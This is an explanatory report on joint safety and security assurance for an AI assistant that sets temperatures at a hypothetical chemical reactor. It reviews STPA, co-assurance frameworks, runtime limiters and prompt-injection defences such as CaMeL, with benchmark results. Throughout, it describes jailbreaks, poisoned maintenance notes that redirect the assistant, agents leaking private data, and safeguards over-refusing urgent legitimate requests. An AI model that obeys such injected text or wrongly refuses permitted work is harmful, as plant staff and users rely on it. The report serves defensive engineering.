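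The temperature limit would not stop an operator from causing extra shutdowns by running every batch slightly warm, but engineers can add a constraint for that. If they assumed one shutdown in ten years when deciding how reliable the valve had to be, a second shutdown within that time should lead to a review. Staff can count shutdowns without knowing anyone's motive, although reviewers will have to consider motives when they look for the cause.

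### Enforceable limits for tool-using agents

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use STPA to find rules that software can enforce on an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools. They wanted guarantees, which filters and model-based judges cannot give.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In one scenario, which involves no attack, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues.

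The researchers adapt STPA to start from the people affected. They identify what each person values, turn those values into losses, and ask which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so another loss is a late update. The resulting requirements are that notification emails must not contain private information unless the user authorises it, and that the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change.

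A model might misread requirements written in ordinary language, so the researchers turn them into two precise specifications. The first limits data flow. People who are not attending an event may not see its details, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and an email must leave out data its recipient may not see. The second limits the order of tool use, so that every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee.

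Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply four kinds of rule. A blocklist forbids some flows, such as emailing private data to someone not entitled to it. A "mustlist" requires others, such as the notification after a change. An allowlist lets safe actions proceed without asking the user, and a confirmation list sends doubtful cases to the user. The aim is to ask only when a decision could lead to a real loss, because people who see too many warnings stop reading them.

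The rules depend on labels, which the researchers propose adding through an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each tool would have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a confirmation.

They tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs. The checker tries every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move an event and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules allow useful work in this small example. The test does not show that longer sequences are safe, or that the labels would be correct in practice.

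Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept tool calls. They left tests on real tools and workflows to future work, along with the question of whether users would tire of confirmations. Labels from unknown suppliers would need certification or some other basis for trust. The study covers only agents with a narrow task, because the researchers think a general-purpose agent's scope makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

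At the reactor, a similar rule could keep text in maintenance notes from influencing the set point, which would protect against the contractor. It would offer less protection against a hostile operator, whose requests come from a trusted source, so the plant would still need the product's temperature limit.

### How requirements interact

Once the analysis has produced safety and security requirements, engineers need to check how they affect each other. Kolb and colleagues use four categories from earlier research: conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement, antagonism (or conflict) and independence. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses the same four and reports a case study in which the results for the same events differed dramatically depending on how they interacted.

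**Dependency** means that one property relies on the other. Nigam and colleagues give the example of an airbag, which is not safe if an intruder can easily set it off. The reactor's shut-off valve depends on security less directly, because its failure probability is valid only if nobody has falsified the test dates.

**Reinforcement** means that a measure taken for safety also helps security, or the reverse. Nigam and colleagues point out that a message with an authentication code needs no separate checksum, because the code also reveals accidental corruption. The temperature limit at the reactor serves both purposes too, since it blocks an unsafe temperature whether it comes from a typing error or a deliberate request.

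Safety and security measures can conflict. A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. A lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds lets people escape, but a burglar can then open it by setting off the alarm. *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, by Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, describes conflicts in both directions. Strong authentication can delay an urgent safety action, and remote access for maintenance can give attackers another way in.

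**Independence** means that neither affects the other. Encrypting the plant's payroll, for instance, should make no difference to the reactor's cooling.

The assistant's safeguards create a conflict if they refuse a legitimate emergency request. Suppose operators urgently ask for a lower temperature 20 times a year, and a strict filter wrongly refuses 2% of these requests, or one every two and a half years. If every refusal let the reactor overheat, overheating would rise from once to five times in ten years, and the expected time between accidents would fall from about 1,140 years to about 230. This estimate is pessimistic because operators could often prevent overheating by using the console, but a filter meant to protect the reactor could clearly make it more dangerous.

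The plant could apply the strict filter only to temperature increases, but it would then also need a lower limit, or a rule that stops the feed before the temperature falls too far. In some reactions, cold material builds up without reacting and then releases its heat all at once when it warms. An STPA table helps to reveal this conflict because it covers commands that the assistant fails to send as well as those it should not send. A list of attacks would probably omit the wrongly refused request.

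The calendar agent's requirements may conflict too. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, forbidding any email after the agent has listed events. But if the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, this rule would also block the notification that the mustlist requires. They offer more flexible options, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

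### Evidence on the methods

Leveson and Thomas make the strongest claim for any of these methods, that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. Their claim is also about hazard analysis in general, not specifically about attacks. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) likewise dealt only with safety.

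Studies that cover security tend to be small. The people who proposed the data-flow extension of STPA-Sec compared it with the original on one system, a digital car key. Thron and colleagues combined STPA with security and human-factors analysis on one defence example. They found important requirements where the disciplines met, some of which they say would otherwise have been missed. However, they judged the result qualitatively and had no separate team using another method for comparison.

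Surveys show that the field is scattered. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020) examined 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 and found no method that clearly stood out. Seven of them used STPA or a related method, and only three focused on testing. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods and found that none had introduced a new way to represent or measure interactions between safety and security. They concluded that these interactions were "still ill-understood".

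Most of this work predates tool-using language models, so it can't show which method would find the most ways to misuse one. Researchers could test this fairly by giving the same assistant to several teams, each using a different method, and comparing the teams' findings with what skilled attackers later achieved.

Engineers have also begun to use language models to help with hazard analysis, which gives attackers another target. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies, among other hazards, a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the reactor's engineers gave the poisoned maintenance notes to a tool like this, the notes could influence both the assistant and the analysis meant to find the assistant's weaknesses.

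## How safety and security teams build a joint argument

After the hazard analysis, the reactor's owner still has to convince someone, such as a regulator or an independent assessor, that the protection is good enough. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Security teams make similar arguments about protection against attackers. Co-assurance means justifying the safety and security of one system, either together or separately with planned exchanges of information between the teams.

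Companies can run a single process for safety and security, revise an existing safety case to allow for attackers, or keep two processes that exchange information at agreed points. Engineers developed these approaches for conventional equipment, so applying them to the reactor's assistant is an extrapolation.

### A single process

Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues point out in *Integrating Security within the Safety Demonstration of a Smart Device* that companies do not want to pay for assurance twice, or to discover late in a project that a safety measure conflicts with a security measure. A single process can help avoid both problems, partly because specialists who share a workshop can settle such conflicts immediately.

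Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue against full unification, mainly because the two fields assess risk differently. Security specialists consider an attacker's motivation as well as severity and likelihood, and they find likelihood much harder to estimate than safety engineers do. A unified method needs a common scale, and Johnson and Kelly think any such scale discards too much information about uncertainty. At the reactor, the valve's failure probability comes from a known failure rate, but the probability that an operator turns hostile this year would be little more than a guess, and multiplying the two would produce a number that looks as reliable as the first.

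Safety engineers value openness and assume a benevolent operator, whereas security specialists accept secrecy as a legitimate control and assume an intelligent opponent. Such an opponent can use a transparent safety argument to find the system's weaknesses. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) add in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* that redundancy creates more work for security specialists, because every extra component gives an attacker more options.

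Other objections are practical. Security teams are often small and short of qualified people, so they cannot attend every workshop the safety team holds. Several security patches may also come out before the teams can repeat a joint analysis.

Johnson and Kelly also point out that industry has not widely adopted any unified method. This is weaker evidence, because companies may keep separate departments out of habit, and other forms of integration have been slow to spread too. The British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (November 2025) reported that there were still no examples of tools or practice for integrating safety and human-factors work with "Secure by Design", an approach that builds in security from the start.

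### A safety case that admits an attacker

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, start from an existing safety case, set out as claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. They then ask how an attacker would affect each claim, look for security controls that could restore it, and check how those controls would affect the design. The hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise their estimate of how likely each one is to lead to an accident.

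Their example is an outline case for a small device, such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The main changes are these:

| Claim | Case without an attacker | Case with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The device delivers an acceptable service | Often leaves its assumptions about the surroundings unstated | States who might attack and with what resources; adds claims that the device protects confidential information and does not help attacks on itself or others |
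| It will remain acceptable | Covers component failures and changes in the surroundings | Also covers malicious events, and protection that weakens as attackers improve |
| Its configuration is right | Covers the settings | Adds independent checks and limits access to the configuration tools |
| Users know how to operate it | Covers normal operation | Adds security awareness |
| The delivered device matches the one that engineers evaluated | Covers small differences between versions | Also covers tampering in the supply chain |
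| Engineers have dealt with its weaknesses | Covers weaknesses in the product | Also covers attacks on its development and on the evidence, such as a tool that conceals its findings |

A safety case includes confidentiality because information can help an attacker. A saboteur who had a list of the reactor's temperature limits, for instance, would know what to ask the assistant for.

The original claim about the reactor's shut-off valve is that it will fail in no more than about one in 114 emergencies, and the evidence includes a record of each yearly test. Once an attacker is possible, the engineers also have to claim that the records are genuine. To support that, they need to know who can edit the records and whether anybody would notice a change. If they rely on an access log for this, they need a reason to trust the log. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues recommend an explicit claim that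 the evidence is trustworthy, which engineers may need to break down by the organisation that supplied each piece.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud propose finding the threats with an eight-step risk assessment that runs alongside the revision of the case. The team describes the system and its possible attackers, makes a preliminary analysis, then works out specific attack scenarios. It concentrates on large consequences and on differences from the existing analysis, and reconsiders whether it assumed the right attackers before reporting the results. The team can then match claims to a NIST catalogue of security controls. For example, the claim about configuration matches controls that divide duties between people and give each person only the access they need.

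British employers must reduce risks to their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud expect it to be hard to show that security risks have been reduced this far. An engineer can calculate how much a second valve would reduce a risk and compare that with its price, but nobody has a similar figure for how much a stricter password rule would hinder a determined attacker.

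Their outline gives good reason to think that attackers affect most of a safety argument, since few of the argument's claims stayed the same. But it is a worked example, so it provides no evidence that revised safety cases prevent more accidents.

### Separate processes with planned exchanges

Johnson and Kelly prefer to keep the two teams separate, each with its own methods and experts. The teams meet at planned synchronisation points to give each other the information they need. Johnson and Kelly call this approach independent co-assurance, and it is the basis of their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). *Assuring Safety and Security*, Johnson's doctoral thesis (2020), describes three models in the framework, a conceptual model that sets out this philosophy, one for technical risk, and one for people and organisations.

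Johnson and Kelly restated principles for software safety as principles for security, to give the teams a common structure. Engineers must define requirements that address the software's contribution to vulnerabilities, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them into more detailed ones, and show that the software meets them. They must also find and reduce any vulnerabilities that the software's own behaviour introduces. The more the software contributes to the overall risk, the more confident they should be that they have done these things. Because the safety argument follows the same pattern, each team can see which of its claims depend on the other's work.

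The technical risk model has five steps:

1. The teams agree on goals, vocabulary and synchronisation points.
2. Each team models its own assurance process.
3. Each team sets out its own argument.
4. The teams link related items, such as a vulnerability and the hazard it contributes to.
5. They update the links when something changes, and trace the effects.

Each link has a stated meaning. A vulnerability may cause a failure, the prospect of a dangerous effect may motivate an attack, and a security control may conflict with a safety requirement. The teams use the links to build a technical risk argument about dangers that arise when safety and security interact and that either team could miss on its own.

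This argument can be correct on paper and still mislead. A socio-technical argument therefore gives reasons to trust it. Some reasons concern the analysis directly, such as the analysts' competence and the suitability of their tools. Others affect it indirectly, such as whether anyone has authority over interactions between safety and security, and whether information arrives within a set time. At the reactor, correctly showing how jailbreaks could lead to overheating would be useless if the testers' report went unread for four months.

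### A network linking two standards

Johnson and colleagues applied the technical model to 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 requirements from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They sorted all 48 into seven types. One type, on resources and timing, contains a safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum response time and a security requirement on the allocation of computing resources.

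They then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked conditions in which each condition's probability depends on the conditions that feed into it. A user enters which classes of security requirement the system has violated, and the network calculates the probabilities that these violations have compromised the system's resources and timing, its behaviour when something fails, or its communication. If malware took processor time that the reactor's shutdown logic needs, a security specialist would enter a violation of resource allocation, and the safety team would see a higher probability that the shutdown acts too late. The safety team could respond without learning the details of Common Criteria.

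The result depends on the links, which came from expert judgement. Johnson and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method, to document their reasoning so that others could examine and challenge it. They acknowledge that the model has few states, assumes that engineers can always correct a violation, and does not represent time. They also did not model the full safety and security arguments, so the network shows which type of safety requirement is at risk but not which claim in a safety case has failed.

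A jailbreak would expose a different weakness. The hostile operator has logged in properly, the clocks are correct, and no program has used more than its share of computing time. A security specialist could truthfully enter all these requirements as satisfied, and the network's estimate of danger would not rise. The plant would need to add a condition such as "an authorised user can obtain a forbidden set point", and test results to estimate its effect.

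### Evidence for the framework

Johnson's thesis reports what she calls a partial evaluation of the framework. Her case studies included insulin pumps, the British nuclear regulator's assessment principles, railway signalling, digital forensics and the network linking the two standards. She concluded that the framework had "some utility" in modelling relationships between the two fields and finding gaps in how people and organisations handled them.

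The evidence supports only this modest claim. Johnson and colleagues concede that they could not fully show how the framework handles trade-offs without a complete industrial project. A stronger test would be to give similar projects to teams using a unified process and teams using SSAF, then compare the conflicts each found, how early they found them and how much the work cost.

In seminar slides, Johnson (2021) listed problems that a solution must address, including that engineers still gave too little thought to an attacker's intent and that safety and security models diverged over time. These two problems would affect the reactor, where intent distinguishes a typing error from an attack and the developer may update the AI model often.

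### British guidance

The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, published *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The code recommends coordinating safety and security without fully integrating them. It warns that in many companies the two lines of management meet only at a very senior level, where people may lack the technical knowledge to make the teams work together. If safety and security goals conflict, the business must make a deliberate decision based on risk.

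The code contains 15 shared principles, and Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* reproduces several of them. The code makes the board accountable for both safety and security, and requires the organisation to define how it governs the interaction between them. Under the code, engineers should also always assume an adverse environment. This goes further than IEC TR 63069, which lets safety engineers assume that security countermeasures work.

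The code does not set out a structure for the joint argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, addressed this in March 2025 with its guidance *Security Informed Safety*, which extends the IET's technical principles and uses SSAF to build a co-assurance case. The guidance also covers how to align the two teams' work over a system's life. According to the SCSC's mid-2025 page *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the club was still working on how to evaluate the combined risks, including those that emerge during operation and trade-offs between safety and security. The reactor's owner would need that advice because its assistant may change while the plant is running.

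### Machine learning

In *AI Safety and Security* (2025), John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, writes that engineers have long known that attacks can affect safety but have not integrated safety and security well. He says machine learning now challenges the two disciplines both separately and together, though he also sees opportunities in it. He aims to organise the shared problems and help set a research agenda, so the paper gives engineers a starting point rather than a procedure they could apply to an assistant.

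Even the first step of SSAF, agreeing on a vocabulary, is harder with AI. A Royal Society (2026) blog post on AI in safety-critical systems defines security as withstanding "malicious or inadvertent perturbations". Lin and colleagues reserve the word for deliberate attacks. The operator's mistake of typing 180 degrees instead of 108 might therefore be a security problem under the Royal Society's definition, but would be a safety problem under Lin and colleagues'. The club had paused its own work on mapping the two vocabularies.

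### The three approaches at the reactor

A single process at the reactor would have the clear advantage that one team would consider every dangerous request, without anyone first having to decide whether it was a bored operator's joke or an attack. But the people who know most about the model work for its developer, which also sells it to schools and law firms, so they are unlikely to attend the plant's workshops. Even if the plant merged its safety and security departments, it would still have to exchange information with the developer.

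A revised safety case would suit the shutdown function well. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues applied security-informed safety to smart devices, which have the essential property that users cannot program new functions into them. The shutdown function shares this property, but the assistant lacks it because an operator can give it a new task in a sentence.

Several claims about the assistant would therefore be hard to support:

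- **Configuration.** The plant can control who edits the assistant's settings, but a hostile user can leave the settings alone and still change its behaviour.
- **Training.** A course for operators would reduce mistakes, but it might also show a hostile operator what to try.
- **Equivalence.** If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can replace the version the plant evaluated without delivering anything to the plant.

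The usual grading of attackers also becomes unstable. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues use five levels, from A, a person without access to the system, to E, an expert who can build special tools and large test rigs and influence expert insiders. Developing a jailbreak may take someone at level D or E, but once it is public, an operator at level B, who has access but no security training, could copy it. The safety case would have to record how widely known the attack is as well as how hard it was to invent.

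Separate processes with planned exchanges fit the reactor best, mainly because the plant and the developer are already separate organizations. The plant can use a revised safety case for its own equipment and exchange information with the developer about the model. This works only if the developer agrees to take part. British assessors of smart devices for nuclear plants audit the supplier's processes in detail, but a small chemical plant may have little power to demand such an audit from an AI company.

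### What each team needs from the other

SSAF leaves each project to decide what to exchange. For the reactor, the list would include at least the following:

| From the safety team | From the security team |
|---|---|
| Which set points are dangerous for each product | Who can put text in front of the assistant, including contractors |
| How often the safety case assumes the reactor will overheat | How long testers needed to obtain a dangerous set point, and with what skill, tools and number of attempts |
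| Which records the case relies on, such as valve tests | Who could falsify those records |
| Which requests must never be delayed, such as urgent cooling | How often the safeguards wrongly refuse those requests |
| Planned changes to products, limits or protection | Changes to the model or its filters, and newly published attacks |

The safety team needs to know a successful attack's effect, what resources it takes and whether it works repeatedly, but it does not need the exact wording. Johnson and Kelly's SSAF lets the security team withhold that wording, because it includes steps for restricting what the teams share.

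Meeting on a fixed timetable is unlikely to be enough. If the teams meet every 13 weeks and attacks become known at random times, the safety team will learn of each attack six and a half weeks late on average, and 13 weeks late at worst. In the earlier example, letting an operator overheat the reactor every month raised the expected accident rate from one in 1,140 years to one in about 60. If a new attack did this and the safety team didn't hear of it for 13 weeks, the chance of an accident in that time would rise from about 0.02% to 0.4%.

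Better triggers are events that could make an assumption false, such as a new version of the model, a newly published jailbreak, an added product, or a second shutdown in a ten-year period when engineers expected only one. Regular meetings would still help catch changes that nobody recognised as important.

### A hazard caused only by persuasion

Suppose a user persuades the assistant to raise and lower the set point all night. Every temperature stays within the limit, but repeated heating and cooling can eventually crack metal. The engineers had dismissed this hazard because an operator would have had to type at the console until morning, and nobody had a reason to. Now a single request to the assistant is enough, and the hazard's only credible cause is a user who persuades the assistant to do it.

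Safety and security teams each have a reason to leave deliberate misuse by a model's users to the other. The safety team finds no faulty part or honest mistake behind it, and the security team finds no intruder. Definitions do not settle which team is responsible, because the intent to cause harm suggests a security problem, while harm passing from the system to the outside world suggests a safety problem.

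The safety team should probably own the hazard, because the danger outlasts any particular cause. Even if the developer blocks this kind of persuasion, a later version of the model might cycle the temperature by mistake. If the security team owned the hazard, it might close the entry as soon as the attack stopped working. The security team should own the estimate of how hard it is to persuade the model, since the safety team cannot judge that.

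Somebody also has to be responsible for the connection between them. Johnson and colleagues expect companies to create a role for managing the joint argument, much like a systems integrator, because otherwise people will overlook goals that belong to neither team. At the reactor, this person would need enough authority to keep the hazard open when both teams want to close it, so the role could not be limited to arranging meetings.

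### One test result, two arguments

Security testers who act as attackers are often called a red team. Suppose the reactor's red team takes 40 minutes to find a request that makes every batch run too warm, and the request works each time they repeat it. This result disproves the claim in the security argument that an operator would need at least a week to find such a request. It also disproves the claim in the safety argument that the reactor would overheat once in ten years, because that figure was based partly on the assistant refusing such requests.

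If the teams respond separately, each may damage the other's argument. The security team might install a stricter filter that also refuses urgent cooling requests, which could make accidents more frequent. The safety team might require a second person to approve every temperature increase, and the security team would then have to check whether operators know each other's passwords.

The teams therefore need to assess both changes together, against the same version of each argument. SSAF's links would help them find the affected claims, but the Bayesian network could not represent the whole exchange, because its arrows run from security violations to safety effects and cannot form a loop. The teams would have to work through each round of changes separately until neither side's latest fix undermined the other's assumptions.

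If the red team finds nothing and the safety and security arguments both cite its report, a single oversight by the testers could make both arguments wrong. The joint argument should therefore count the report only once, and the teams should look for evidence that does not depend on it, such as a test showing that the control system rejects dangerous set points regardless of what the assistant sends.

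## Designs that limit what a manipulated model can do

The AI Security Institute's testers have got past the safeguards of every system they examined, so a cautious engineer can design a plant on the assumption that someone already has a jailbreak and the model may produce any output at any time. The engineer then bases the safety claim on simpler parts around the model. At the reactor, the plant has to stay safe even when the assistant sends the worst set point it can.

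### Guards that work without AI

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) calls this strategy the dependability perspective and contrasts it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the model itself reliable through training, testing and built-in safeguards. The paper favours the dependability perspective for serious hazards because strong assurance requires engineers to understand how a component works, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) adds that developers build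 AI with methods very different from those in conventional safety standards, so they need a different argument for its safety.

A guard, or runtime monitor, checks a system's behaviour against a safety requirement while the system runs, and intervenes if the check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an uncrewed, AI-controlled aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. Neither system has to infer the AI's goal.

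A guard for the reactor is easy to build because an ordinary thermometer measures the dangerous quantity. A guard for a self-driving car is much harder to build because it has to locate pedestrians, and usually only another AI component can do this. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the vehicle's job. For instance, a shuttle bus with its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

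Nuclear power stations usually have three layers of this kind. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it operating within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

### The reactor redesigned

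The reactor has a control system and a shutdown function, but no limitation system. Its engineers could add a limiter, a small conventional program that checks every set point from the assistant or the console. The limiter holds a permitted temperature range for each product and rejects any set point outside it. It can also enforce other constraints from the hazard analysis, such as requiring the reactor to be empty before a change of product. The assistant can't edit the limiter's table or the record of which product is in the reactor, and an operator needs a second person's approval to change either.

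The limiter is simple enough to test completely. With five products and temperatures from 0 to 300 degrees in steps of a tenth, there are 15,005 combinations. A test program can try them all, leaving no overlooked combination for an attacker to find. Rules that depend on earlier events create more cases, but engineers can still analyse them.

The shutdown function stays separate from the assistant and has no network connection to the limiter. Engineers can change its activation temperature only at its own locked cabinet.

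Suppose a hostile operator now asks for a dangerous temperature every day for years. If the limiter only just meets SIL 1, it fails dangerously about once in 11 years, and the operator's next request then overheats the reactor. If staff repair the limiter each time this happens, and the reactor also overheats once in ten years for other reasons, it will overheat about 1.9 times in ten years. Since the valve fails in one of every 114 emergencies, the plant can expect an accident about once in 610 years. With a limiter that only just meets SIL 2, it can expect one about every 1,050 years. Without a limiter, an operator who overheated the reactor every month reduced the expected time between accidents to about 60 years.

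Even if the operator asked ten times a day, these results would barely change, because the limiter's failure rate now determines how often the operator succeeds. The calculation assumes that the limiter and the valve fail for unrelated reasons and every permitted temperature leaves enough margin for normal disturbances.

The redesign therefore restores some claims to ordinary functional safety, but leaves others outside it:

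| Claim | Can engineers assure it to a SIL? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown function stops the feed when the reactor overheats | Yes, SIL 2 with yearly tests | It responds to temperature, whatever the cause |
| The limiter blocks every set point outside the permitted range | Yes, if they develop it to the standard | It has few inputs and hardware with known failure rates |
| The assistant refuses dangerous requests | No | Its users can keep searching for an exception |
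| The assistant's summaries are true | No | Nobody can test every note and question it might receive |
| Nobody will sabotage the valve or forge its test records | No | This depends on people and on security measures |

The limiter can also give early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, measurements that show when part of a safety argument may be wrong. The number of set points the limiter rejects could be one such indicator. A few rejections a year probably come from typing mistakes, but 300 in one shift would call for an investigation.

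### Least privilege and confirmation

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. The plant could run two copies of the assistant. One would read the maintenance notes and answer questions but could not change set points. The other would send set points but receive only the operator's request and the temperature readings, so a poisoned note would never reach it.

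Broad permissions often don't limit a manipulated model enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant with permission to send email can still send confidential data in a message that looks normal. To prevent this, software has to check each action, including where its contents came from and who will receive them.

The plant could also ask the operator to confirm any large change. The confirmation screen should show the number from the limiter, because a manipulated assistant might describe the change wrongly. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, so frequent requests for confirmation would probably achieve little. Confirmation can expose a poisoned note, but it won't stop a hostile operator, who will approve the change.

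### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a more general defence against prompt injection. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the actions to take. It does not see any untrusted material.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts particular items, such as a name or a date. It has no access to tools.
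3. Conventional software runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each action, a rule checks these labels and allows or blocks the action.

The labels are necessary because separation protects only the plan. If the plan is to email a report to an address in a document, someone who alters the document can't add an action but might change the address. A rule can block the email because the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source.

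At the reactor, an operator might ask the assistant to lower the temperature by two degrees if, according to the notes, a pump is still out of service. The quarantined model would return only yes or no. A poisoned note could make that answer wrong, but it couldn't change the size of the reduction.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it gives no protection against a hostile operator.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including its branches, before the agent sees the screen. Further checks can stop the task if they detect an attack.

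### Security and lost usefulness

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as booking hotels while some of the material they read contains hidden instructions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites the original result for CaMeL, which completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also cites an even smaller loss of usefulness for Progent, which applies rules to an agent's use of tools.

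Later tests of CaMeL were less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for a rival system. The rival's developers ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL for it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also promotes its own system, found that CaMeL blocked every attack but greatly reduced usefulness. With the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, so separating the two models was not enough by itself.

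Some defences use another AI model as the guard. *CT0* (2026) tested one that stopped most attacks but also prevented many legitimate tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | 76.3%, down from 79.4% | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* |
| CaMeL, adapted rerun | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | *SecureClaw* |
| AI model as guard | 4 of 64, down from 16 | 13 of 32, down from 23 | *CT0* |

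These tests used different models and settings, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. They also used prepared attacks, so a low count is weak evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. CaMeL has stronger support than its count of zero, because the argument for its security is based on which data can reach which action.

Agents generally complete fewer ordinary tasks under stricter rules. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with the benchmark's built-in defence alone. Adding a rule about where data came from reduced this to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which forbids consequential actions once untrusted content is in the agent's working material, reduced it to 33.2%.

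Agents can recover some of this loss if, when a rule blocks an action, they try to construct an acceptable one instead of stopping. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that does this. In its tests, no attacks succeeded, and the system completed 1,640 of 2,240 tasks under attack. However, the baseline was unusually weak, since undefended agents in the same setup completed only 9 of 120 ordinary tasks securely.

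Some cases defeat any rule based on where data comes from. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that several independent systems fail on the same few cases, including one where the user wants the agent to make a payment that a document tells it to make. It calls this a "semantic limit" of such defences. The same problem arises at the reactor if a technician writes that the next batch should run two degrees cooler and the operator tells the assistant to follow the note. Blocking the instruction makes the assistant less useful, but a rule that allows it also lets in a poisoned note. The limiter at least keeps the resulting temperature within range.

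### Routes that remain

A sequence of permitted actions can still cause harm. An operator who raises and lowers the temperature all night may crack the reactor without ever exceeding the limit. CaMeL checks each action separately, so it can miss such sequences. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with rules that cover a whole plan, for example that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without prior approval. Their software maps all the states the plan could reach, and a checking program searches the map for violations before the agent acts. If the checker finds one, it sends the offending path to the privileged model, which can then revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may also reject some safe plans.

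This still covers only one plan at a time, so forty separate requests during the night would produce forty acceptable plans. The limiter could add up all the temperature changes in a day and reject any increase that exceeds a fixed total. But engineers can write this rule only if they already know that repeated heating is dangerous.

The engineers could stop an operator from running every batch slightly warm by narrowing each permitted range or limiting the hours spent near the top of it, but either change would give honest operators less freedom.

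Misleading advice is harder to block because the assistant's job is to inform people. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the tested defence stopped every injection except one. A user had asked an agent to book a hotel, and the agent booked the right one but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended another. The security policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, so the software worked as intended, but the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. The quotation was harmless in this case, but the assistant at the reactor could quote a false record of a valve test.

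Showing people the original records helps, but they may still misread the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Kegworth air crash of 1989, in which 47 people died after the pilots shut down the working engine, although several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the other. The valve tests should therefore follow a fixed schedule that the assistant's advice cannot change.

### Classifiers as protective layers

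Developers can also surround a model with classifiers, which are filters trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that offered rewards of up to $15,000 for getting past an early version. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying. None got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

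The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of prepared jailbreak attempts, while the model's own training blocked 14%.

The test also revealed an implementation error outside the classifiers. Participants could receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the filter had detected harm. A safety engineer would compare this to a shutoff valve that closes late even though its sensor works.

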